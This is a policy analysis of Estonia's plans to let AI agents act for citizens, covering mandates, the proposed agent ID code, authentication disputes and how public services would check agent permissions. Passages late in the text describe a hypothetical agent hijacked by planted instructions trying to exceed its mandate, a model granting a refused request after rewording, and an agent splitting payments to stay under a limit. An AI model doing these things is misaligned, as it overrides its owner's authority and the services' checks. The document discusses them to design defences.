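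This result is impressive, but it doesn't show how reliable the tool is. Ilves knew that the amendment contained an error when he asked about it. A fair test would use many bills, most of them sound, and count false alarms as well as errors found. He acknowledges that some of the warnings marked "high risk" are pedantic. A more serious limitation is that the tool, according to modparl, reads only the draft bill and not existing law. The models in the original experiment had both texts, so the finished tool might miss the kind of mistake that inspired it.

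AInauten repeats a summary saying that Estonia uses AI to catch legal errors before they become law. This overstates the government's role, since a private citizen built the tool and officials tried it out. The new drafting rules would not have prevented the gambling error, and Parliament would need its own check, because the rules apply to legislation that the government prepares. The finance minister stressed in ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* that the bill containing the error was not a government bill.

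### The "agentic state" and its critics

Ilves sees the episode as support for a larger argument, which he and others have developed as "the agentic state". Defense One (2025) reports on a white paper that their group released at a summit in October 2025, with a contribution from the Estonian government. The group is based in Estonia, and its members come from the Ukrainian and US governments, the European Union and the World Bank. The paper describes how leaders could use AI to draft and implement policies and laws, and to offer more services at lower cost.

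Earlier digital reforms put forms online but left the offices and procedures behind them largely unchanged, and officials still did the work of connecting one step to the next. Agents can do much of that work. But a government that only adds agents to its old procedures will arguably gain little, because those procedures were designed around the limits of human clerks. On this argument, it should reconsider the structure of its offices as well as their tools, a view the Estonian prime minister also expressed at the summit. Without such changes, a country with fewer workers each year may have worse services.

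Ilves adds that useful software has become so cheap to make that citizens need not wait for the state. In the interview with modparl he imagines journalists and associations running their own checks on legislation, and countries exchanging descriptions of what works without sharing code. He argues that the important thing is to learn from mistakes and improve quickly. Деловые ведомости's *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии* (2026) reports that he has been responsible on the Eesti.ai council for bringing AI into the public sector since October 2026, which puts him in a position to act on these ideas.

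The audit gives reasons for caution. Agents that act on wrong records will make more mistakes, and make them faster, than officials who notice when something looks odd. The auditors also found that money ran out for upkeep. Building tools cheaply could make this worse, because a ministry that can build fifty tools in a month then has fifty to maintain. Ilves, for example, was soon looking for organisations willing to take care of Apsakaleidja. AI will probably make the code cheaper to maintain, but someone in the ministry must still know when the rules have changed and check that the tool follows them.

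Accountability is a harder problem. Riigikontroll warns of wrong or discriminatory decisions when nobody can reproduce or check how a system reached them. Maar, who leads Eesti.ai, lists similar dangers in an interview with the newspaper Eesti Elu, including people being unable to tell whether an automated tool played a part in their case, or what part it played. It also matters who chose this course, and França (2026) wrote a thesis at the University of Tartu on the democratic legitimacy of the way Estonia governs Bürokratt. This question will become more pressing if the assistant moves from giving information to filing applications, because its designers will then shape how people obtain their rights.

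Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a mistake can do. Ilves wants the state to try things and improve them fast. The OECD entry draws nearly the opposite lesson from Bürokratt, "measure ten times, cut once", because people expect public services to be secure and reliable from the first day. Ilves's approach suits a bill-checking tool, since a false alarm takes up only ten minutes of a lawyer's time and the tool's makers can improve it in use. The OECD entry's caution suits an agent that decides benefit claims, where a wrong refusal may leave a family unable to pay the rent and the next version of the software would come too late to help them.

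## How a person gives an agent limited authority

An agent that deals with the state for a citizen needs the citizen's authority. The easiest way to give it at present is to log in with the eID and let the agent work in the open session. In a demonstration in March 2026, a coding agent (an AI agent made for writing and running programs) made Estonian tax payments. Estonia still has no identifier for agents, so a public office has no official way to tell an agent's work from its owner's.

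If an agent working in its owner's session pays the wrong amount, the records show that the owner paid it. An owner who blames the agent can't use those records to support the claim, and an owner who made the mistake by hand can falsely blame an agent.

The agent also inherits everything the owner may do. In the Tax and Customs Board's portal, Ilves found more than 191 permissions that a user can grant for tax and customs reporting alone. A human helper might need three of them, but an agent in the owner's session has them all. The same eID also opens the state portal.

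The eID has separate PINs for logging in and for signing, so an agent in an open session can't produce a legally binding signature until the owner enters the signing PIN. But many actions need no signature, and an owner who has approved requests all morning may enter the PIN without reading what they are signing.

### The accountant's mandate

Estonia solved this problem for human helpers years ago. An accountant there can file a company's taxes under her own identity. The company's owner opens the permissions menu in the tax portal, enters the accountant's personal code and selects what she may do. If he changes accountants, he only has to remove her permissions. She can still log in for her other clients, and he doesn't need to replace his PIN code because he never gave it to her.

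Estonians use the same arrangement for more than taxes. Parents look up their children's prescriptions and school records, and adults manage an elderly parent's affairs through the health portal. On a company's bank account, one employee can only view the balance, another can prepare payments, and only a board member can approve those above a set amount. The bank account is the closest model for agents because it separates preparing a payment from approving it.

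Ilves argues that all of these are forms of mandate, each linking two identifiers. The person granting the authority often signs the mandate digitally. The example below shows what a mandate for a bookkeeping agent might look like with the financial limit that the government's June plan would add. The carpenter and the other details are invented.

| Part of the mandate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who grants it | Mari Tamm, a self-employed carpenter, under her personal code |
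| Who receives it | The agent code linked to Mari Tamm |
| Scope | At the Tax and Customs Board: view her tax account, prepare VAT returns, draw up tax payments |
| Limit | No payment above €500, and no payment at all without her approval |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if she withdraws it |

Under this mandate, the agent could prepare the February return but not file it. It couldn't open her prescriptions, because the mandate covers only one office. Its authority would end on 1 April even if Tamm had forgotten about the agent. These limits depend on the tax authority's own software checking the mandate at each step, which RIA is studying as part of its Aruait project.

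A mandate can't make an agent competent. An agent that stays within every limit may still enter the wrong figure in a VAT return, so Tamm has to read the return before she files it. A limit on payments also doesn't protect the information the agent is allowed to see.

The scope is also hard to get right. With 191 permissions, Tamm could describe the job exactly, but few people would work through such a list for one chore. A single box marked "taxes" would be easy to tick but far too broad. Somebody will probably offer ready-made bundles of permissions, such as "bookkeeping, without filing". Most people will accept a bundle unchanged, so its designer will in effect decide how much access most agents get.

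### Pääsuke, the shared system for mandates

A mandate is useful only if the office that gets a request can see it. Pääsuke, the state's mandate system, lets a company manage its mandates in one place. If each office kept its own list, as the tax authority does, a company that deals with ten offices would have to maintain ten lists and might forget to remove a former employee from one of them.

RIA (2026) published a legal opinion from February 2026 that examines the system and defines two roles. A data provider sends Pääsuke information about mandates, and a data recipient lets people use those mandates in its own service. For example, a register of company board members could be the provider, and an office that issues building permits could be the recipient. When someone applied for a permit in a company's name, the office could rely on the register's information instead of asking for a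 letter of authority.

Providers must be public bodies or private ones that carry out a public task, while recipients can be public bodies or any legal person connected to the system, which appears to allow banks and other companies. The stricter rule for providers makes sense because a false mandate would mislead every service that relied on it. Both definitions cover only bodies that have connected to Pääsuke, so a mandate there can't be used at an office that hasn't connected.

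Pääsuke was built for people and organisations. Ilves describes its table as two columns of codes, one for whoever grants a mandate and one for whoever receives it. Each entry is a personal code or a company's registry number. Software has neither, so an owner who wants to authorise an agent has nothing to enter in the second column. The agent code would fill this gap.

In the design that Ilves described in August 2026, an agent code would have the same format as a personal code but come from a visibly different series and be kept in a separate register. The working assumption was that it would begin with 9. The first digit of a personal code indicates the holder's sex and century of birth and is between 3 and 6 for everyone alive today, so an official could recognise an agent code at a glance.

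Existing databases have room for the new codes because the format stays the same, but offices still have to test their software. The next six digits of a personal code are the holder's date of birth, and a program that calculates age from them would reject an agent code or return a meaningless age.

### From the June plan to the November bill

Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced on 16 June 2026 that he had approved "an AI personal identification code" (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). According to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), AI was to act for people, companies and organisations within defined limits, in a way that others could verify and audit. Michal wanted it to be clear who was acting for whom, with what rights, and who was ultimately responsible.

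The measure then passed to Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry. She had earlier run e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity for running a company online. In *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (September 2026), Vahtras called for closing an "accountability gap" and discussed what a system for registering agents could look like.

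The draft law that followed in October was much narrower than the June plan, which would have let both individuals and companies register agents and allowed each person several. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, the draft allowed only individuals to register, with one agent each. The government would see how this worked before deciding on anything further.

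Starting small limits the damage if the design is wrong. But it leaves out companies, which have the most obvious use for agents and were the subject of Vahtras's article. A company could still benefit indirectly by giving a mandate to its accountant, who would use an agent under her own code. It isn't clear that she may do this, because an owner who trusts an accountant's judgment hasn't necessarily agreed to let an AI model read the company's books. Mandates would need another entry stating whether the recipient may pass the authority on to software.

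The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026, just under five months after Michal's announcement. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the Public Information Act so that people can register a unique agent code linking them to software that acts on their behalf. The Lithuanian news site 15min gives the same purpose in *Estijos vyriausybė pritarė planams suteikti specialius kodus DI agentams*.

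The bill now needs three readings in parliament, and Estonia holds a parliamentary election in March 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a parliament's term ends, so the government has only a few months to pass this one, unless the next government wants to start again.

### What the bill creates and what it leaves out

The bill would create an agent code and a shared register to look it up in. An office that received a request under a code could find the person behind it, which is an improvement on the open session.

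An agent's authority would come from the mandates its owner attached to its code. The code alone would give it none, just as an accountant's personal code doesn't entitle them to see anyone's taxes. Registration also wouldn't give the agent a secure way to log in or sign, which became the main objection to the October draft.

An agent with a code would act for a person, using powers that the person already has and has chosen to lend. It would not have legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name. Much of the early news coverage described a far bigger change. Bloomberg's headline in June was "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers". A former Estonian minister wrote in a national newspaper that the country was preparing to create "the world's first official non-human member of society". Ilves replied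 that the plan gives agents neither new rights nor legal personhood.

The government contributed to this confusion. Michal's phrase used the name of the number that every resident has, and the government officially promised "digital identities for AI agents". By October Vahtras was explaining that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, and would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Vahtras's description is the accurate one, and "agent code" is a better name than "AI ID code". However, Ilves writes that Estonia is not "(now)" aiming to grant agents rights, which leaves open the possibility that it will later.

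### One code for many agents

Ilves calls the code a "digital twin" of the person, though he asks his readers for a better term. The twin stands between a person and whatever software they use. Ilves takes this idea from Taavi Kotka, who is also a former government chief information officer. Kotka points out that someone may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day. A register of them all would be out of date by the evening, so people need one separate digital identity that they can entrust to all their machines.

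This is a good answer to anyone who wants the state to register every program. It also shows that Daily Baltic's phrase "one agent each" can mean two things. If the limit applies to agents, Tamm has to choose between her bookkeeping agent and another that renews her permits. If it applies to codes, she can use both under the same code. Kotka's argument and Vahtras's explanation both fit the second reading better.

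However, an office that checks only a shared code can't tell which agent is using it. Suppose Tamm lets one agent prepare her VAT returns and another handle a relative's medical appointments. If both mandates belong to the same code, the office can't stop the bookkeeping agent from using the medical mandate. X-Road members can keep permissions apart by running separate programs, but a shared code would combine them again. The log would show that one of Tamm's agents had acted, but not which.

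The design could avoid this. Ilves describes the twin as linked to one or many agents "and their delegations", which suggests a second level with separate permissions for each piece of software. Tamm's own equipment or a company she trusts could manage that level, so the state would not need to know about every version of the software. But someone would have to build it, and an office would need a way to see which agent sent a request. Until then, it is safest to use each code for only one job.

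### Cybernetica's objection

The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company often described as an architect of Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments to the ministry, it called the October draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared. It advised the ministries not to approve the draft as written, warning that doing so could be dangerous.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told ERR that this is mainly because registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent also needs strong authentication (a reliable way to prove that it is the agent entitled to use the code) and a way to sign. Both would have to be about as secure as an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID.

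Like the personal code, an agent code would identify the agent without proving that a request came from it. If an office acted on any request that carried the right code, anyone who had seen the code could make requests in the agent's name. If the agent proved its identity with something weak, such as a password saved in a file, an attacker would steal the password instead of attacking the owner's Smart-ID. Ansper warned that giving broad authority to weakly protected agents could lower the security of the whole system, including for people whose own eID is secure.

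It is hard to give an agent a credential as strong as an ID card. The card keeps a secret key in a chip, and its owner enters a PIN each time she uses the key. Entering the PIN is also evidence that a person meant to sign. When an agent works overnight on a server, nobody is there to enter a PIN, so the server must be able to use the key by itself. Engineers can protect such a key well, but a signature made with it shows only that the software reached the signing step. For binding acts, it would be safer for the agent to prepare the document and the owner to sign it with her own eID. This would also fit RIA's principle that permission to act shouldn't include permission to sign.

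Cybernetica has a commercial interest because it developed the technology behind Smart-ID and could get work if strong authentication were required. The argument still holds, and Ilves's design is consistent with it. He describes an identity that a person's software "can authenticate as and act through", which requires more than an entry in a register.

The remaining disagreement is whether to start with a small register and learn from it, as Vahtras wants, or to work out the security before the law passes, as Cybernetica wants. Starting with the register would do little harm as long as no office let an agent do anything based on its code alone, but it would become dangerous once one office did. Parliament could guard against this by requiring offices to refuse agent codes until a secure login for agents exists.

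### What an entry in the register proves

The Data Protection Inspectorate, Estonia's privacy regulator, doubted how much an entry in the register would prove. Police can use a car's number plate to find its registered keeper, but the plate doesn't show who was driving, and thieves can copy it. Similarly, an entry for Tamm's agent code would show that she had registered it, but not that her agent sent a particular request or that she had asked for what the agent did. Teige also thinks the harder question is who authorised the action.

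A signed mandate would show what Tamm had allowed and when, and a secure login would tie the request to her software. But no identifier can rule out that her own agent, acting within a valid mandate, did something she never wanted, perhaps because someone else had planted instructions in a web page it read.

The absence of an agent code would prove even less, so an office couldn't assume that a person had made the request themselves. Registration would be optional, and an agent that keeps using its owner's open session would look exactly like its owner, as it does now. This would make it harder for the bill to achieve its stated purpose. According to Деловые ведомости, the bill is meant to distinguish people's actions clearly from those of their agents, and to make the agents' actions safe, controllable and linked to a particular person. The register by itself would provide only the link,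 and only for owners who choose to use it.

Most people would probably choose the code if it were more convenient than sharing a session, so offices have to give registered agents something useful, such as a direct connection that doesn't break whenever a web page changes. If registration only added a form to fill in, it would attract the most careful owners, whose agents worry the state least.

Vahtras defends the need for regulation with everyday examples. People already use agents to go through their email, check bank balances and compare phone contracts. Agents also find cheap flights, choose seats and buy the tickets, for which they may need the owner's credit card details. The danger is real, but the flight example is not a very good argument for the bill, because a foreign airline has no reason to look up an Estonian register and a code would not keep the card details safe. The code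 would help most at Estonian public offices and at companies that already use the personal code, such as banks.

### The missing approvals

The ministry gave other bodies 12 days to comment on the draft. By 19 October, Деловые ведомости reported, practitioners, public agencies and lawyers had criticised it, while the other ministries had not commented. When the deadline passed, no ministry had approved it. The only government body to approve it was the State Chancellery, which coordinates the Eesti.ai programme that produced the idea.

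A ministry that didn't reply didn't necessarily object. Twelve days is little time to study a new kind of identifier that could affect every register in the country, and a ministry that hadn't finished reading would be right not to approve. The cabinet also accepted the bill on 12 November, whatever the ministers' officials had thought in October. Still, the ministries run many of the services that would have to recognise the code. A law can create the code quickly, but the code will be of little use if those services don't adapt their software to it.

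Supporters have called the plan a bold step, and critics have called it a PR stunt. The critics have some grounds, because Michal said openly in June that the government wants to be first in the world. There is also a practical reason to move quickly, because agents already work in their owners' sessions and this habit gets harder to break with every month that people have no alternative. But the bill would end the habit only in combination with mandates for agents, a secure login and offices that accept both, and a shorter consultation does not bring those any sooner.

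### Identifiers and credentials

Most other countries would approach the problem differently. Ilves says that when identity specialists abroad talk about digital identity, they usually mean a credential. A credential is a token that its holder presents to prove something, ideally without revealing anything else. The EU digital identity wallet, an app that EU law requires every member state to offer, works this way. For instance, its holder could prove to a shop that she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth.

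Estonia has credentials too, in the eID, but its services are organised around the identifier. For agents, the difference would affect how an owner grants authority and takes it back. Under the Estonian approach, Tamm changes an entry in a table of mandates, and every office that consults the table sees the change. With a credential, she would issue her agent a signed token authorising its holder to prepare her VAT returns until 31 March. The tax authority would check the token's signature and would not need to look up the agent.

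| | Identifier, as in the agent code | Credential, as in the EU wallet |
|---|---|---|
| What the office receives | A code it can look up | A signed token it can check |
| Withdrawing authority | The owner changes the central record | The office must check whether the owner has cancelled the token |
| Privacy | One code makes an agent's actions easy to join up | Separate tokens can reveal less to each office |
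| Main security risk | Offices may trust the code without proof of who is using it | A thief may use a copied token unless it is tied to a secret key |

Giving an agent a permanent identifier suits a country where every register already uses the same kind of number, and it makes the agent's actions easier to reconstruct afterwards. But it is worse for privacy, because everything the agent does, from taxes to medical appointments, would carry the same code. A credential could instead be issued for a single task and then expire. It would also be easier to use abroad, because an office in Portugal could check a signed token in a common European format without access to Estonia's table of mandates.

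The two approaches can work together. Tamm's agent code could stay in the Estonian register as a lasting record of whose agent it is, and the agent could use a short-lived token, tied to a secret key, for each job. The token would provide the proof of entitlement that Ansper found missing from the draft, and could stop her bookkeeping agent from using the medical mandate even though both agents shared a code.

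## How a public service checks what an agent may do

The limits an owner sets on an agent's authority have no effect unless the receiving system, meaning the public service or register that accepts or refuses each request, checks them. Estonian services don't yet have a common way to check personal agents, but RIA is working on one in its Aruait project.

### What Aruait is meant to produce

Aruait started in May 2026 and ends in April 2028. Its budget of one million euros, partly from the EU, comes to about €42,000 a month. The invitation to the launch event, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Aruait Info Day* (2026), promised "the world's first sovereign governance layer for public-sector AI agents". This is a grand description of a project that will mostly produce analysis, guidance and a test. RIA lists four areas of work:

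- how a service can establish whom an agent represents and what it may see or do
- what a service needs to know about an agent and whoever is responsible for it, and whether existing systems can supply this
- which technical standards are suitable, and what Estonia has to add to them
- a pilot of one complete service process, to test how agents cooperate with it, whether the permission checks work and what evidence each action leaves

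The pilot is probably the most valuable part, because a permission check that looks complete in the design can still fail when an applicant changes their mind halfway through. It should also establish which steps software can handle and which need a person. By late October RIA had not named the service it would use or set a date for consulting suppliers.

Aruait is working out how offices should check agent codes, while the Eesti.ai programme works on how owners grant authority. If parliament passes the agent code bill before the March 2027 election, people could have codes a year or more before Aruait finishes that work. Each office would then have to refuse agents or devise its own check, and RIA warns of services growing into "fragmented, disconnected systems".

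### Reading, acting and signing

On most websites, someone who logs in to see a form can also fill it in and send it. For agents, RIA wants services to treat reading, acting and signing as separate permissions.

It makes sense to check separately whether an agent may read records, draft applications, submit them, and sign documents, because mistakes in each have different consequences. If an agent reads a record it should not have seen, nobody can undo that. A bad draft does little harm until somebody submits it. A submitted application may incur a fee or start a legal deadline, though the applicant can often withdraw it. A digital signature legally commits the signer to everything in the document.

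When an agent reads data, RIA wants the service to establish what information the agent may retrieve, for whom and for what purpose. Software can check the first two against a mandate, but purpose is much harder to check. An agent can declare that it needs an address for a permit application, and the service can confirm that the mandate allows this, but the service cannot find out what the agent does with the address later.

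### The check as a rule

RIA has published principles for Aruait but not an exact rule. The principles suggest one like this, under which a service carries out an agent's request only if all four conditions hold:

1. The agent has proved that it is entitled to use the agent code it presents.
2. A valid mandate covers this action and this data.
3. The person who gave the mandate has not withdrawn it.
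4. If the step needs a human signature, the right person has signed this exact document.

The service refuses the request unless it can confirm that every condition holds. It should refuse even when the mandate system is down, because otherwise an attacker would only need to wait for an outage or cause one.

The proof of identity could cover the company that runs the agent, known as the operator, as well as the agent's owner. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the British consultancy Public Digital, proposes that services begin by checking the operator's digital signature. The Estonian agent code would identify only the owner. If a popular bookkeeping agent had a serious fault, an office that checked operators could block every copy at once, which it could not do with agent codes alone because they would not show which owners used that agent. RIA could include the operator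 when it decides what offices need to know about agents.

A mandate is valid only if it is still in force and the person had the right to grant it. Nobody can authorise an agent to read a stranger's tax file, because they have no right to read it themselves. The service also has to check whether the person has withdrawn the mandate at every request that matters. If it checked only when the agent logged in each morning, the agent could still act that afternoon for someone who had withdrawn the mandate at ten o'clock.

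The signature has to apply to one specific document. An Estonian digital signature covers the contents of the signed file, so if an agent altered a figure afterwards, the signature would no longer match the file. An "approve" button gives no such protection unless the service keeps a fixed copy of what the person saw when they pressed it.

Liivak (2026) argues in *Why agent-compatible digital public infrastructure is the next investment governments cannot defer* that services should establish which agent is making a request, whom it represents, what permission it has and who will answer for any mistake. Liivak works for Nortal, which sells such infrastructure to governments, but these are reasonable requirements. The rule covers all of them except accountability, which no automatic check can settle.

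### A building permit, step by step

RIA gives preparing and submitting a permit application as an example of what an agent might do. Suppose Mari Tamm, the imaginary carpenter with a bookkeeping agent, wants to build a workshop beside her house. She gives another agent a mandate to read the official records on her property, draft a building permit application, submit it and answer the municipality's questions until 31 August 2027. Her municipality requires her own signature on the application and on any new drawings. The details are invented, and a real application would have more steps.

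| Date | The agent's request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Read the records on Tamm's property | Accepted | The mandate covers these records |
| 3 May | Look up a neighbour's telephone number in the Population Register | Refused | The mandate doesn't cover the neighbour's data |
| 6 May | Save a draft application | Accepted | The mandate covers drafting, which needs no signature |
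| 7 May | Submit the application | Refused | Tamm has not signed it |
| 8 May | Submit the application with Tamm's signature | Accepted | All four conditions hold |
| 21 May | Send a new drawing that Tamm signed on 19 May | Refused | Tamm withdrew the mandate on 20 May |

The agent had a sensible reason to request the neighbour's number, because the workshop would stand close to the boundary and an early conversation might prevent an objection. The service still has to refuse. Widening the mandate wouldn't help, because Tamm herself has no right to look up her neighbour in the register. Loosemore recommends giving a reason with every refusal. Here the service could add that the municipality will contact the neighbour, so that the agent doesn't look for the number elsewhere.

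The refusal on 7 May only delays the application. The service can keep the draft and ask Tamm to read and sign it.

On 20 May Tamm hires an architect and no longer needs the agent. RIA's principle is that withdrawing a permission must prevent further actions under it. This does not undo earlier actions, so the municipality continues to process the application of 8 May. If Tamm wants to abandon the workshop, she has to withdraw the application as well. The service should explain this when she withdraws the mandate, because many people would assume that dismissing the agent cancels its work.

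Tamm's signature on the new drawing is still genuine, but the agent no longer has the authority to deliver the drawing. She can send it herself. The municipality must start sending its questions to her, or a deadline might pass while its letters go to software that can't reply. The agent may still have copies of the records it read on 3 May, because withdrawing a mandate doesn't delete anything from its operator's computers.

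The municipality also needs to define exactly when a submission counts. If Tamm withdrew the mandate while the agent was uploading the third of five files, the service should discard the upload rather than register an incomplete application.

### The case for limits in the receiving system

According to the trade news site ComplexDiscovery, "Kratt Nation", a paper by an Estonian working group, argues that an agent's limits should be built into the systems that receive its actions. The main alternative is to train or instruct the agent to do only what its owner has allowed.

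The working group's position suits public offices well. A municipality controls its own permit service but not the personal agents that contact it. It can apply the same rule to every agent, whichever AI model the agent uses, and test the rule before anyone depends on it. A conventional program will refuse the request for the neighbour's number every time, while an AI model that has refused it a hundred times might grant it if someone rewords it.

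Loosemore gives another reason for the service's own checks, which is that they protect the service even from a hijacked agent that ignores the limits of its permission. Suppose Tamm's permit agent goes wrong, through a fault or because someone planted instructions in a document it read. It tries to open her prescriptions, file a tax return and submit an unsigned application. Every attempt fails, and the offices don't need to know why the agent made it. The agent can still read the property records and fill the draft with nonsense, but that is much less dangerous than giving it full access to Tamm's open session.

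However, a register that omits one of these checks is open to any faulty agent that finds it. Much of what a personal agent does also never reaches a public office. If Tamm's agent emails her drawings to a builder she dislikes, the municipality cannot stop it, so her own software still needs limits on what it does elsewhere.

The choice also affects what investigators can learn afterwards. The municipality's log can show which condition failed, but only the operator might have a record of why the agent made the request.

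### Harm that passes every check

An agent can do damage without exceeding its mandate. techUK (2026), the British technology industry's trade association, describes how out-of-date or incomplete information about a service can lead an authorised agent to choose the wrong document type or eligibility category. Such errors produce invalid applications, create more work for officials and make registers less accurate. For example, Tamm's agent might describe the workshop as a garden shed because the form doesn't explain the difference. If Tamm signs without noticing, all four conditions hold, but the municipality receives a false application.

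techUK blames the service in such cases, for telling the agent too little. That is often fair, since a human applicant who found the form confusing would probably telephone the office. But an agent can also misread a perfectly clear form. Liivak's remedy is to publish rules in a form that software can read, so the service could immediately reject a "shed" of 90 square metres. This would catch contradictions between entries, but not an entry that is plausible and wrong.

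Permitted steps can also add up to something the owner never intended. If a mandate allows payments of up to €500, an agent could make twenty payments of €490 and spend €9,800 without breaking the limit. A service that checks each request separately would approve them all. The tax authority could prevent this by adding a monthly limit to the mandate and keeping a running total.

Running counts are much harder to keep when an agent spreads its requests over several offices. The municipality, the tax authority and the health system each see only the requests they receive. To notice that the requests together reveal too much about a family, somebody would need a record of all the agent's activity across the offices. Estonia has avoided collecting records centrally like this since the 1990s. Tamm could keep the record on her own equipment, but then one of the limits would again depend on her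 software and not on the receiving system.

Neither arrangement can prevent poor judgement. An agent may apply for a large workshop when a smaller one would have met Tamm's needs, or propose a site that is legal but will annoy the neighbours for years. No mandate can list every unwise choice. Although Tamm gave the job to an agent partly to avoid reading applications, she has to read this one to notice such problems.

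The rule also applies only to agents that declare themselves, and Loosemore warns that many will work unannounced inside a person's ordinary browser or app. He therefore recommends treating a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action. The service should add its own safeguards to actions with serious consequences, whoever appears to be taking them. These could include a spending cap, a new confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action.

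Such limits would have made the twenty payments harder even if the agent had used Tamm's own login. They also inconvenience people who do everything themselves, so confirmations are better reserved for steps that are unusual or hard to reverse. Tamm already has to confirm the building permit application by entering her signing PIN.

### Existing standards, and what is missing

Developers already have tools for much of this. OAuth 2.0, an internet standard from 2012, lets a program use part of someone's account without knowing their password. Many people have used it, for instance to let a calendar app read appointments from their email account.

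In Tamm's case, the permit agent would send her to the state's login page. She would log in there with her eID, read a description of the access the agent is requesting, and approve it. The login service would then give the agent a short-lived token that lists what the agent may do. The agent would include this token in each request to the municipality, and would never see her PIN.

Basic OAuth is not precise enough to enforce some of the rule, because its permissions are often broad labels such as "read permits". A later extension lets a token specify a particular plot, action or amount. Another lets it name both the person and the software acting for them, so that the service can tell them apart. Developers can also tie a token to a secret key to guard against the use of stolen tokens. Tokens should expire within minutes, or the service should check with the issuer each time, so that withdrawing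 permission takes effect quickly.

OpenID Connect, a standard built on top of OAuth, establishes who has logged in, which OAuth alone does not. Estonia's government login service already uses it. Loosemore expects systems like these to remain the foundation. He sees the new problem as turning a person's instruction into clear limits that another organisation can check without demanding more information about the person than it needs.

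Agents also have to find out what a service can do. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, gives AI software a common way to discover and use outside tools. A municipality could offer tools called "read property record", "save draft" and "submit application", each with a description and a list of the information it requires. These would resemble X-Road's fixed templates, except that an AI model would choose among them. The protocol can use OAuth to control access, but it can't determine what Tamm has allowed.

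For Estonia, most of the remaining work is in joining these standards to its own systems:

| Part of the check | What Estonia has | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | The eID for people and certificates for X-Road members | A secure login for agents |
| Mandate | Pääsuke, for people and organisations | Agents as recipients, and shared names for actions and data |
| Withdrawal | Owners can remove mandates | A check for withdrawal before every important step |
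| Signature | Digital signing with the eID | A list of steps that need a signature, and a way for agents to request one |

Agreeing on what the shared names mean may take the longest. If one municipality includes changes to drawings in "submit application" and another doesn't, the same mandate will give an agent different powers in each. Officials and lawyers have to agree on the meaning for each service, and a technical standard can't replace that agreement. Liivak expects the law to develop service by service too.

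Payment companies are further ahead. Loosemore reports early schemes that combine a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record, but doesn't know whether this approach will work for benefits, health or housing. The doubt is reasonable because software can check a payment's amount and recipient against a limit, whereas a benefit claim may depend on whether someone's illness prevents them from working.

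### When agents write the applications

A valid mandate does not reduce the number of applications an office receives. Writing to a public office used to take time and patience, and AI can remove most of that effort. According to Loosemore, objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them.

This evidence concerns people using AI, not independent agents. Loosemore found that the published cases involve individuals, professional representatives and campaigns, and that autonomous agents have not yet begun to flood services. Loosemore's forecast of an "imminent explosion in demand", made in an opinion column for Computer Weekly, goes well beyond those cases. Evidence from one municipality also can't show what will happen elsewhere, especially with building permits. A permit application needs drawings and an applicant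 who wants to build, while an objection to a tax bill may need only a letter.

Even so, a smaller increase could cause trouble in a small state. Suppose a rural municipality gets 200 objections a year and spends three hours on each, or 600 hours. Five times as many objections would take 3,000 hours, enough work for nearly two full-time officials. A large city might move staff from another department to help, but a municipality with only one tax specialist could not.

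More applications don't necessarily mean abuse. Some of the Dutch objections may have come from owners who had overpaid for years and hadn't known how to complain. An office that treated every AI-written objection as spam would shut out the people AI helps most. It would do better to judge objections by their content and count how many succeed. If objections increase but the success rate stays the same, the original valuations were probably wrong.

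Offices can still reduce the work each application creates. A service could check immediately that all the documents are there and the figures agree, and return incomplete applications before they reach an official. It could ask for facts in separate fields, since an AI model can produce eight pages of argument as easily as one. But instant replies let an agent submit hundreds of slightly different versions until one passes. Agent codes would let the service limit repeated attempts by the same owner, even if the owner switched software. The limit should also cover people who apply without a code, or owners would have a reason not to declare their agents.

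## When software may make an official decision

A municipality that receives more applications than its officials can read could let software decide some of them. In an automated administrative procedure, an information system makes an official decision or takes an official step without an official's direct involvement. Estonia has automated some decisions for years, mainly in taxation. In 2026 its government sent parliament a bill that would set general rules for the practice.

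### Preparing, proposing and deciding

Suppose a widow asks her municipality for help with a heating bill. Software could prepare the decision by fetching her income from the tax register and adding up her costs. It could propose a decision by drafting a refusal for an official to approve. Or it could make the decision itself and send her the refusal. She might get the same letter in all three cases, but in the last, no official has considered whether to send it.

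Software that is only meant to propose decisions can end up making them. An official who has to approve 200 drafts in a working day of seven and a half hours has two and a quarter minutes for each. That is long enough to notice a missing name, but not to find out why a widow's income doubled in March. The software then determines nearly all the outcomes, even though the official formally decides every case.

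Software can also decide a case by rejecting an incomplete application. Ivo Pilving, who chairs the administrative law chamber of Estonia's Supreme Court, describes an example in lecture slides. A man named Tammer needed a psychiatrist's certificate for an application to the police and could not get one in time because of long waiting lists. The police portal would not accept his application without it, so he applied late. The Supreme Court excused the delay because the law requires authorities to accept an incomplete application and give the applicant time to complete it.

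Most of the judges did not consider the portal's design unlawful. A dissenting opinion concluded that portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them. The dissent makes better practical sense, because someone a portal turns away has no refusal to appeal. A service that checks applications instantly can still point out a missing document, as long as it lets the applicant submit the rest.

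### What Estonia already automates

Tax assessment is the clearest example of software making official decisions. At a hearing of the constitutional committee of Estonia's parliament on 2 June 2026, an opposition member said that software already produces large numbers of land tax and income tax assessments without a person's direct involvement (Riigikogu põhiseaduskomisjon, 2026). Pilving added that software handles parts of decisions on tree-felling permits.

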